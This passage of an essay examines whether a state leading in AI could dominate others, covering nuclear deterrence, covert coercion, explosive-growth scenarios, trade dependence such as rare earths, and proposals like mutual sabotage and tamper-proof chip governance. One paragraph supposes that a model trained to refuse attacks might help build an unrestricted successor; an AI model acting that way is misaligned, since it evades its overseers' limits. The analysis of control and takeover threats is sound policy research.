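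### Nine nuclear states and everybody else

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The debate about second strikes concerns only them. The other 184 members of the United Nations have none, and several of the nine would have trouble deterring an American AI leader. Russia and China can clearly reach the United States. North Korea has tested missiles with the range to do so, though its arsenal is small. India, Pakistan and Israel have built their forces with nearer enemies in mind. Britain has submarines that could reach America, but unlike France, it draws their missiles from a pool that the United States maintains.

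Germany, Japan and Canada rely on American nuclear weapons, which protect them from every country except the United States. Defenders of the existing-order reply often cite these countries, but a secure second strike in Russia or China would do little to protect them in a dispute with Washington. They would have to rely on the other three checks, or on the losses an invader would suffer in a conventional war. President Macron offered in 2025 to discuss extending France's nuclear protection to other European countries, but it is hard to imagine a French president risking a nuclear attack on Paris over an American tariff on German cars.

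Goldstein and Salib make the same point about third countries generally. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine's fate to risk a nuclear war. They conclude that if deterrence survives, a state that loses the AI race can still protect its own territory but loses much of its influence elsewhere. The AI leader could win conventional wars in countries without nuclear weapons, and the other nuclear powers would probably let it. In their example, if China won the race, the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

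A country without nuclear weapons could try to build some, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran partly because they feared it would do so. An AI leader that was better at finding secret laboratories, and would lose less by going to war, could stop such a programme more easily. North Korea completed its programme while its artillery could bombard Seoul. An AI leader able to disable that artillery might have attacked before the programme was finished.

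### Coercion below war

Nuclear weapons offer little protection against harm too small to justify their use. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program, in Ukraine. It spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. Several nuclear states were among the victims. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia, and Washington responded with sanctions and criminal charges. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can feel safer in smaller conflicts.

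There is a limit to how much harm an AI leader could do to a nuclear-armed state without risking war. In 2018 the American government said that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating non-nuclear attack, such as one on its population or infrastructure. But a patient AI leader could stay well below that limit. A state that would risk war over the sudden loss of 10% of its national income might not risk it over 1%, and after ten losses of 1% it would be 9.6% poorer. The state might not even know whom to blame, because an AI leader that was very good at hacking could cause faults in ports, banks or power stations that looked like accidents.

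Countries that use the leader's technology would be even easier to hurt. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", by which a government could have its companies slow down a foreign customer's AI or quietly make it less accurate, and then deny it. A complete cutoff like the one in June 2026 is at least visible to everyone, so the victims can protest. The leader could also control what others know. Gupta reports that the satellite company Planet Labs agreed, at the White House's request, to withhold its images of Iran and the surrounding area during the war, with case-by-case exceptions.

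Influence over public opinion is even harder to deter. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated online campaign for the candidate who had come first. Nobody proposed a military response, though Romania belongs to NATO. It is uncertain how many votes the campaign changed. If an AI leader could reliably persuade voters abroad, it could help elect governments that agreed with it, and would not need to threaten them.

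Past cyber attacks give some reason to doubt that states can be coerced this way. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness found that cyber operations between rival states rarely produced concessions. An attacker that wants a concession has to say who it is and what it wants, and the victim can then repair the weakness. Secret attacks can damage a country without making it obey. A leader whose AI found new weaknesses faster than others could fix them would avoid this problem, because it could identify itself, make its demand, and still be able to break in again.

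## An economy that outgrows the rest of the world

A state could also become dominant without attacking, hacking or threatening anyone, or breaking a treaty. Tom Davidson describes this route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. If the country leading in AI grew much faster than the others for long enough, it would eventually produce nearly everything, and no coalition could match it. In Pettit's terms, the other states would come under domination without suffering any interference. Davidson calls his conclusions speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

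### How a lead would widen

Large economies have lately grown at a roughly steady rate, doubling about every 30 years. If America and Britain grow at the same rate, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times its size. Davidson thinks that AGI, if it included robots that could do physical work, would make growth speed up as an economy got bigger. Today a country can turn extra output into extra workers only by raising children or admitting immigrants. With AGI it could spend the output on chips and robots, which would do the work of people and produce more output to spend.

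In the essay's simplest model, output at time *t* is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose two countries neither trade nor copy each other, and the first starts twice as large, growing 3% a year to the second's 1.5%. After 20 years the first is 3.5 times as large, and after 30 years it is 11 times as large and growing 30% a year. The formula gives infinite output in the 34th year, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

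But countries trade, and trade lets several small economies grow like one large one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else on its own. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

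The comparison with Britain's eightfold rise is generous, because that rise took from 1500 to 1870 on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's share of world output only tripled, from about 3% to 9%. If the United States grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did after 1700, its share would reach about 53%, barely more than the rest of the world combined. The Second World War left the United States with nearly 50% of the world's industrial output, according to Prospect's *After America*, but its share then fell as Europe and Japan rebuilt with American help.

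The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the most likely version of the scenario is that this bloc outgrows authoritarian countries by extending its export controls on AI chips. Japan and Canada would be part of the bloc, but they would have reason to worry that some of its members might later outgrow the others. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or that AI might make promises easier to enforce.

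A lead in output might still be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of new technology to discover and others would catch up. To keep its position, it could use the lead to claim resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to overtake.

### How long it would take

How long the leader takes to go from 25% to 90% of world output depends on how much faster it grows than everyone else. If its share is *s*, the ratio of its output to the rest's is s/(1 − s), which has to rise 27-fold, from 1/3 to 9. If the leader grows at annual rate *g* and the rest at *h*, this takes ln 27 / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)) years.

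| Leader's growth per year | Rest's growth per year | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 5 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 | 27 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 |

If the leader's economy grows 30% a year, it reaches 90% of world output in about 14 years, and at 100% a year it does so in about five. At 5%, still a remarkable rate for a rich country, it would take 171 years. The starting share matters much less. Measured at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences, the American share is only about 15%, but at 30% growth, starting from that share adds less than three years.

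No large economy has come close to growing 30% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, calls growth of world output above that rate "explosive" and notes that income per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady pace for 150 years. He also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up very much.

The last two rows matter most for weaker states because they show what happens if the rest of the world also grows quickly. If other economies start growing at the leader's rate after a delay, the leader's share stops rising once they do. With growth of 100% a year, a delay of eight months leaves the leader at 34%, and a delay of two years leaves it at 56%. If whole economies trailed the leader as closely as open-weight models trail the frontier, no economy would outgrow the rest of the world at these growth rates. The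 same delay would raise the leader's share more if growth kept accelerating, as it does in Davidson's model, because the leader would gain more each month.

The larger the leader's share of world output, the harder it would be for other states to balance against it militarily. If a leader with a quarter of world output spends 3% of it on its armed forces, the rest of the world can match it by spending 1% of theirs. At a 50% share, the rest would have to spend 3%, and at 90% they would have to spend 27%, more than most countries have sustained outside a major war. Brooks and Wohlforth described this kind of threshold. But a state with a secure second strike could still defend its own territory without matching the leader's spending.

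### Gaining from trade and needing it

A country can gain from trade that it does not need. Its need for a trade is the dependence Hirschman described, measured by how much it would lose, and for how long, if the trade stopped. A rich country gains from importing coffee, but a month without it would only annoy people, while a month without imported insulin could kill people with diabetes.

AI could reduce the gains from trade as well as the need for it. Suppose an American factory could build a machine tool for $1 million and a German one could build it for $600,000. Any price between the two benefits both sides. If robots cut the American cost to $650,000, the German firm can no longer charge more than that, and the total gain from the sale falls from $400,000 to $50,000. Under the theory of comparative advantage, some trade would remain worthwhile even if the Americans became better at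 making everything, but their trading partners might not earn much from it.

Resources that machines cannot reproduce are an exception. If AI made goods cheap and plentiful, the leader might bid up the price of copper ore, good land or sites for power stations, and the countries that own them could become richer. But a hegemon would be most tempted to take these resources, so their owners' safety would depend on the other checks.

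No country can currently make everything that advanced industry requires, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that kept growing without trade would take 37 years to recover at 3% a year, about four years at 30%, and 19 months at 100%. A government might never accept a 37-year recovery but could well accept one of 19 months. The leading country might not have to accept any loss, because if it could manage without trade, it could demand terms that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw from trade slowly, so that its output never fell.

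Still, a leader that can survive alone may have reason to compromise, because trade it could do without may be worth a great deal to it. Its partners keep some influence as long as it values that trade.

### Rare earths in 2025

China showed with rare earths in 2025 how much influence a country can get from a small trade that others need. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets used in cars, missiles and robots. China makes about nine tenths of those magnets. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, roughly 0.005% of its goods imports.

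On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. The United States then raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%. By May, Chinese magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters compared with a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it was short of magnets.

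Negotiators meeting in Geneva agreed on 12 May to cut the tariffs to 30% and 10%. Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back licences, and it restricted sales to China of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. After more talks in London in June, both sides began to ease these restrictions. In July the United States also let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip restricted since April. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that this was part of the agreement on magnets. The United States had thus given up some of the protection for its lead in AI because it needed magnets.

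In October the dispute flared up again. On 29 September Washington had extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%. He and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce when they met at Busan in South Korea on 30 October:

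- China suspended the October controls for a year, until 10 November 2026, and promised general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. It also agreed to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.
- The United States halved a 20% tariff that it had tied to the fentanyl trade, kept its general tariff on Chinese goods at 10%, and suspended the rule on half-owned companies and its port fees on Chinese ships for a year.

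The April licensing system stayed in place, so China could slow its exports again without announcing anything new.

Europe sold the United States more than €500 billion of goods in 2024, yet it accepted a 15% tariff in July 2025 without retaliating. Security explains part of this, because Europe relies on American troops and China does not. But the contrast between Europe and China also fits the distinction between gain and need. Americans gained far more from European goods than from Chinese magnets, but most of the European goods would only have become more expensive, whereas factories could not work without the magnets. China also needed American jet engines and design software, among other things, which helps to explain why neither side escalated further.

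### What AI might replace, and how soon

A shortage also gives a country reason to look for substitutes. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, the Japanese government invested in an Australian producer and built up stocks. Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90% to about 60%, but this took more than a decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American producer that plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. AI could help chemists find better ways to separate the metals, or design magnets that do not contain them. It would do less to speed up the opening of mines, which in the United States takes nearly 29 years on average from discovery to production, by S&P Global's estimate, partly because of permits and lawsuits. The leading country would therefore probably still need foreign minerals long after it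 stopped needing foreign programmers.

The leader could need Dutch chip machines and Taiwanese chips for almost as long. Even if superhuman engineers designed replacements, it would still have to build new factories and get them working, which could take years.

Skilled people may be the first thing the leader no longer needs from other countries, at least in AI research. The United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. If AI systems did the research, the leader would no longer have to attract these researchers. Skilled work with machines is harder to automate. In September 2025, American immigration officers arrested 475 people at the site of a battery factory in Georgia, more than 300 of them South Korean, many of whom were installing equipment. Hyundai, one of the factory's owners,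 said this would delay the opening by at least two or three months. The leader would still need such workers until robots could do their jobs.

The United States exports more energy than it imports, so it does not need foreign fuel overall, but its grid cannot keep up with demand from data centres. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports supplied about four fifths of the country's large transformers in 2025. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), summarising an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by the historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, describes the opposite problem in China, which has plenty of electricity and a near monopoly of rare earths but cannot make the most advanced chips. American companies have turned to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which can offer cheap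 energy and money in return for AI technology. A country with automated factories could build its own transformers and solar panels within a few years, so energy would give suppliers only a short-lived hold over it.

A country needs foreign markets mainly because exports pay for imports, so if it imports less, it needs to export less. American exports equal about 11% of national output. But an AI developer that has spent billions training a model wants to sell it to as many people as possible. Davidson expects that a ban on foreign sales would cost American developers much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese rivals. Those developers would lobby to keep selling abroad even if the country could manage without foreign trade.

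A fast-growing country would depend less on outside capital, because it could pay for new investment out of its own output. Until that growth arrives, the need for capital is large and rising. Infobae reports that the big American technology companies committed more than $600 billion to investment in 2026 and raised much of it on credit markets. They can do so partly because the dollar's position lets the United States draw on other countries' savings.

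These needs therefore grow before they shrink. A country racing to build data centres needs more foreign chips, transformers, minerals and money than it did before. Its suppliers have the most influence during construction and may have little afterwards, so a supplier's government that waits to see how AI turns out could have nothing left to bargain with.

### The argument from dispensability

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, makes a similar argument about people and their own governments. It argues that economies and states serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice. Less visibly, companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An institution that treats these people too badly loses their cooperation.

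If AI can do people's work, governments face less pressure to serve their citizens, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys anyone. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' incomes, and one with automated police need not worry that officers will refuse an order. Whoever controls the new wealth can also use it to influence elections, laws and public opinion, which weakens the remaining protections. Companies and governments that hold back fall behind their competitors. Each step may look sensible to those who take it, but people could end up unable to change course.

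The paper applies this reasoning to the relation between societies and their own members. Other countries appear mainly as rivals whose competition pushes governments to adopt AI quickly. The paper does not examine what happens to a weaker state once a hegemon no longer needs it, but the same reasoning applies there, in some ways more strongly. Citizens whose labour is no longer needed may still have a vote, but foreign governments have none in the hegemon's elections, so the hegemon's need for them makes up more of their protection.

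There is some evidence that need matters, but it is disputed. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil answer less to their people because they collect less tax from them. But in a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If Norway's experience holds more widely, institutions that already work well can outlast the need that helped to create them, though relations between states have few institutions as strong as Norway's.

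A state can also be dispensable without coming to harm. Unlike an unemployed person with no savings, who depends on somebody for food, a country has land, workers and neighbours to trade with. If the leader lost interest in the rest of the world, the others could go on trading among themselves and live about as well as before. They are in danger if the leader still wants something from them, such as their minerals, their territory or an end to their own AI programmes, because it could take or demand what it wants without fearing the loss of anything they supply.

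### How fast an economy absorbs AI

Davidson's main doubt about his own scenario is that other countries could copy the leader. Imitating is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that results improved as the model spent longer computing its answers. Davidson thinks publishing the graph was enough to make similar models easier to build. Other countries can also use spies to steal designs, or buy robots and take them apart.

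The leader would also have commercial reasons to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American company could earn a great deal by selling AI that teaches German workers to build robots with their existing machines, but those robots, and the robots that those built in turn, would be in Germany. To outgrow the rest of the world, Washington would have to stop American companies from making such sales. Davidson doubts it would do this unless a small group had seized power or a bloc was trying to shut out authoritarian rivals.

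A commenter on the LessWrong forum replied to the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that leaks would become rare once AI systems did the research, because no people would know the secrets. He thought even a small country with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He may be right about the secrets of AI research, but secrecy does not protect the design of a robot that a customer has bought. His conditions also imply that war and embargoes could still stop a leader in the early stages.

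In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how general-purpose technologies, those that eventually change most industries, spread within countries. He found that the country that spread them most widely gained the most, even if it had not invented them or did not lead in the newest industries. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools across its whole economy. For a similar reason, Japan's success in computer chips in the 1980s did not let it overtake the United States. The process takes decades: Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get most of their productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s.

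On Maddison's figures, the American share of world output rose from about 9% in 1870 to 19% in 1913, which gives an idea of how much a country can gain when it spreads a technology well, though mass immigration also helped. If a country's output grew at that pace relative to the rest of the world's, its share would take about 160 years to rise from 25% to 90%. Slow diffusion does not always favour weaker states, however, because it holds back the countries trying to copy the leader as well as the leader itself. The world could still be unequal even if technology spread slowly.

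Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend this caution to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from people and organisations adopting those products. The last two take longer, because companies have to reorganise work, and mistakes in fields such as medicine are serious enough that users and regulators go slowly. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

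That argument is strongest for existing companies. A government or a new company that built an automated factory from scratch would not have to retrain staff or persuade managers, and Davidson's scenario depends on machines that build more machines. But the factory would still need land, permits, power and minerals, which all take time to obtain.

The evidence up to 2026 fits slow adoption better than explosive growth. From 2022 to 2025 American output grew by between 2% and 3% a year, about as fast as before, and some of that growth came from building data centres rather than using them. The big technology companies planned investment for 2026 equal to about 2% of American output. In *FP! Week In Review #41*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby said that AI was improving extremely fast and had already changed programming, but that companies were not ready to reorganise around it. The newsletter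 also described a scenario in which output grows 50% in 2032 and then 100% a year on average until 2037, and called its economics absurd.

There are signs that AI is speeding up research, but the effect is hard to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own software projects when they could use AI. Early in 2026 it reported that some of the same people now seemed to work about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no gain at all. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers would no longer accept tasks they might have to do without AI. Models have improved since then, but faster programming is only one step in the loop that Davidson describes. The other steps will appear in growth figures only when machines also build factories and power stations.

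### Whether the money would last

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt doubt that the leader could pay for the race. Their essay, published on 20 October 2026 according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), treats the United States and China as two new empires whose power rests on other countries' dependence on their AI. They argue that empires seldom fall to an outside enemy and more often exhaust themselves. Britain, for example, won two world wars but then had to give up much of its empire because of its debts. They also argue that a great power can usually manage only two of three things: leading in technology, keeping commitments around the world and paying for generous welfare.

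In one of their examples, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship so good that it made the rest of the British fleet obsolete. This wiped out a lead that Britain had built up over a century, since Germany could now compete by building the new type. Britain almost doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, while also introducing old-age pensions. A breakthrough in AI could likewise make the leader's existing data centres and chips less valuable and give a rival a chance to compete.

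In 2024 the US federal government paid about $881 billion in interest and spent about $874 billion on defence, according to Infobae, and on the present course interest will be twice the defence budget by about 2036. The essay also considers the possibility that voters will rebel, and mentions opposition to data centres in Texas and Utah. In the June paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) argues that the only constraints on the AI race are financial and physical, because no government is meaningfully regulating it.

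The economist Andrew Watt objects that Ferguson confuses money with real resources. A government that borrows in its own currency can always pay its debts, so they are a policy problem but not a crushing one. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with Britain, which owed large sums in dollars after 1945. But real resources are still limited, so a country has to divide its engineers, electricity and steel between data centres, warships and hospitals.

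The essay and Davidson's scenario differ most over when the growth would arrive. If output grew by 30% a year, a debt equal to one year's output would fall to about a quarter of a year's output within five years, leaving interest aside, and a government could afford technology, armies and welfare together. If growth stayed near 3%, the investment would add to the burden, and investors who had expected more might stop lending. A leader that ran short of money before the growth came would need its lenders and suppliers to keep supporting it, and they could ask for something in return.

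## Proposals to bind the leading AI state

Countries that supply the leader with chips, minerals or money could ask it to accept limits on how it uses its lead. If AI weakened the older checks, such limits would have to replace them, but they would work as checks only if somebody other than the leader could enforce them.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest begin with the danger that China or Russia might attack the United States first if they believed AI was about to let it destroy them as independent states. The United States could lower that risk by convincing them that it would not use such power. Doing so would serve its own interests, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if it won. The promise would protect only other countries' existence. A government that kept it perfectly could still raise tariffs on them or cut off their access to AI models.

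An insincere government can make the same promises as a sincere one, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, which are actions that an insincere government would be unwilling to take. One is a public commitment that would damage the government's reputation if broken. In their model, an aggressive government keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it, *m*, is at least as large as its gain from using its lead against a rival, *V*. Spending money in advance does not help, because a government that secretly planned to attack would spend it too, to avoid an early war that would end its chance to dominate.

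Two problems make it hard to raise *m* high enough. In the power shift problem, a penalty that looks heavy today becomes trivial once the leader has won. A $500 billion loss would cost the United States about 1.6% of a year's national income now, but only about 0.1% after a decade of 30% annual growth. In the type shift problem, a government's aims change after it has made the promise. In 2015 the Obama administration agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

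Reassurance is easier if rivals are unsure what will happen. In the model, a rival does better to wait than to attack as long as the chance that the leader will crush it is smaller than the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm of being crushed. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can produce a decisive lead, a 50% chance that the United States would get that lead, and a 40% chance that it would then use it against the rival. The combined chance of being crushed is 10%. If war would do the rival a fifth as much harm as being crushed, it should wait until that chance reaches 20%. Regular diplomacy and appointing officials with a record of moderation could help keep the chance low.

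This is a good argument that promises could prevent a war, but the promises would not protect anyone afterwards. A rival that accepted a 10% risk and was unlucky would have no remedy.

### What bound the United States after 1945

The United States has bound itself before. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry writes that a state that wins a major war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build institutions that limit its own freedom of action. He argues that after 1945 the United States mostly built institutions, including the International Monetary Fund, a system of trade rules and NATO. Weaker states got a say in American decisions and some protection against both domination and abandonment. In return they accepted American leadership, and the United States got an order that it hoped would outlast the peak of its power.

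No court or army enforced this bargain. NATO's treaty obliges each member to help an ally under attack only with "such action as it deems necessary". In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports without consulting his allies, although the promise to exchange dollars for gold was the basis of the international monetary system. Since 2019 the World Trade Organization has been unable to hear appeals because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

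Ikenberry emphasizes American democracy, which let foreign governments see how Washington made decisions and lobby to change them. He also thinks that institutions become harder to abandon as governments and companies arrange their affairs around them. But the allies also had leverage, because the United States needed their help against the Soviet Union and they could refuse it. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and ordered American forces to leave the country, and the United States complied.

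With decisive AI superiority, Washington would have much less reason to accept the bargain, because it would neither expect to decline nor need allies to win. Ikenberry's argument that institutions become embedded still gives some hope that rules would last if states agreed on them before anyone had such a lead. But rules become embedded because breaking them disrupts trade and cooperation, and a state that needs these less would lose less by breaking the rules.

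### Collateral and locked weapons

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas do not depend on the leader's reputation. The United States could place something valuable in escrow, leaving it with a third party that would keep it if the United States broke its word. If that were money, the third party would eventually have to return it, and the United States could attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips. The United States could put many of its chips in a country it does not control and keep using them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

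Placing half of the leader's AI chips in a host state would give another state real power over the leader, though not very much. If the leader doubled its stock of chips every year, losing half of them would set it back by about a year. It might also try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. The choice of host also matters. American companies already place AI chips in the Gulf states, but those governments would be poor guardians because they rely on American protection.

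The United States could also make itself unable to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A simpler version is a missile that switches itself off when it enters a rival's airspace. To rely on such locks, rivals would need to know that the locks worked, that most of the arsenal had them, and that the United States was not building unlocked weapons elsewhere.

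Developers could likewise train AI models to refuse to help attack another country. But they cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's parameters can easily undo the training. A model that refused to help with an attack might also help build a successor that would assist with one.

A working guarantee would meet Pettit's standard better than any promise, because it would remove the leader's option of interfering. But foreigners would have to inspect the leader's laboratories to be sure the guarantee worked, and they would need some way to respond to a violation.

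Automatic punishment has the same weakness. Patell and Guest mention the "snapback" rule in the UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 agreement with Iran, which restores sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The sanctions still depended on states willing and able to carry them out, even against a country as weak as Iran.

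### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a restraint that relies on the threat of sabotage rather than on trust. They expect that if a state tried to win sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could hack its training runs or, in the last resort, bomb its data centres. Because every government can foresee this, none should make the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and holds that the United States and China are already in this position.

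Sabotage gives power to other states, but only to a very few. China could probably damage an American project, whereas Canada or Indonesia could do little. Sabotage also has to work before the lead is decisive, so it is a way to prevent an AI hegemon and can't help states that already live under one.

Whether a state would carry out the threat depends on three probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the rival's project would lead to domination, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, and *e* the chance that sabotage would start a nuclear war. If the state thinks domination and nuclear war equally bad, sabotage is worth the risk only if *a* × *s* is greater than *e*. If *a* is 10% and *s* is 50%, the state should not accept more than a 5% chance of nuclear war.

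*a* is likely to look small until late. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They accept that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, noting that Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. The threat of war would then become believable when there was little time left to carry it out.

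The threat of sabotage may not restrain the leading AI state. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what would have to change for the threat to deter anyone. Proposals to deter a state this way assume that outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress and that stopping a project at that point prevents superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* addresses the first assumption. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show that its engineers have found a better training method. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a program reportedly written by the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

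Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the threat deters only if the important people on both sides already believe in it, and that there is always someone who is unaware of it. The columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, sees a further difference from the Cold War. He compares the AI race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and either can cause a disaster by accident.

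In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that the proposal assumes the first state with superintelligence could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals. If that is false, nobody has much reason to risk sabotage, but if it is true, the leader has a strong reason to hide its progress, protect its data centres and accept some damage to finish first.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that deterrence is a way to make those threats less dangerous. This is easier to defend than the claim that threatening sabotage will reliably stop a race, but it gives less reason to expect a dependable check on the leading state.

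Sabotage also has to stay mutual. If American AI became much better both at breaking into foreign data centres and at protecting American ones, the United States could stop every rival programme while no rival could stop the American one. By Pimpale's test, that would be a decisive advantage. The sabotage meant to prevent dominance would then produce it, and Washington could justify each attack as deterrence.

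### Rules built into chips

An agreement could instead build the limits into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a security processor to every powerful AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block computations that break agreed rules. In the strictest version, it would accept new rules only with digital signatures from all or most of the participating states, so the leader could not rewrite them alone. The leader could start making chips without the processor, but this would take time and give the others a chance to react.

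Such chips could support two kinds of guarantee. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps its lead but promises not to build anything that would defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful offensive weapons. A balance-of-power guarantee stops anyone from getting far ahead. States could limit the computing power that goes into each model or require the leader to share its best models. They could also make AI chips depend on licences, so that each bloc could switch off much of the others' computing power.

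Aarne and Petrie expect the leading state to prefer a sovereignty guarantee and the others to want a balance of power. The others have good reason, because an agreement can forbid the missile defences engineers can foresee, but the leader may later invent something it does not cover. By then, the weaker states would be too far behind to insist on new terms.

Mutual licences would give other states more power than any promise could. They would also be a large concession for the leader, because a state whose rivals can turn off its computers no longer has decisive superiority.

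Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop, and the AI chips now in data centres do not have it. Some rules may be impossible to write for a chip. For example, a chip steering a drone could hardly detect whether the drone carried parcels or bombs.

Inspectors would also have trouble catching every compromised chip. If they test a random fraction *p* of finished chips and an attacker has tampered with *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one chip in a thousand. That gives a 63% chance of catching an attacker who has tampered with a thousand chips, roughly the minimum a forbidden training run might need. But stealing a model from the system might take only one compromised chip, which inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding. To catch tampering that the tests miss, they would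 have to rely on background checks, cameras and intelligence agencies.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a hidden way to track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied it. Beijing sees a lock designed only by Americans as a threat, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie propose putting two security processors in each chip, one from each bloc, and letting the chip work only if their outputs match. A country outside both blocs could also trust such a chip as long as the blocs did not collude.

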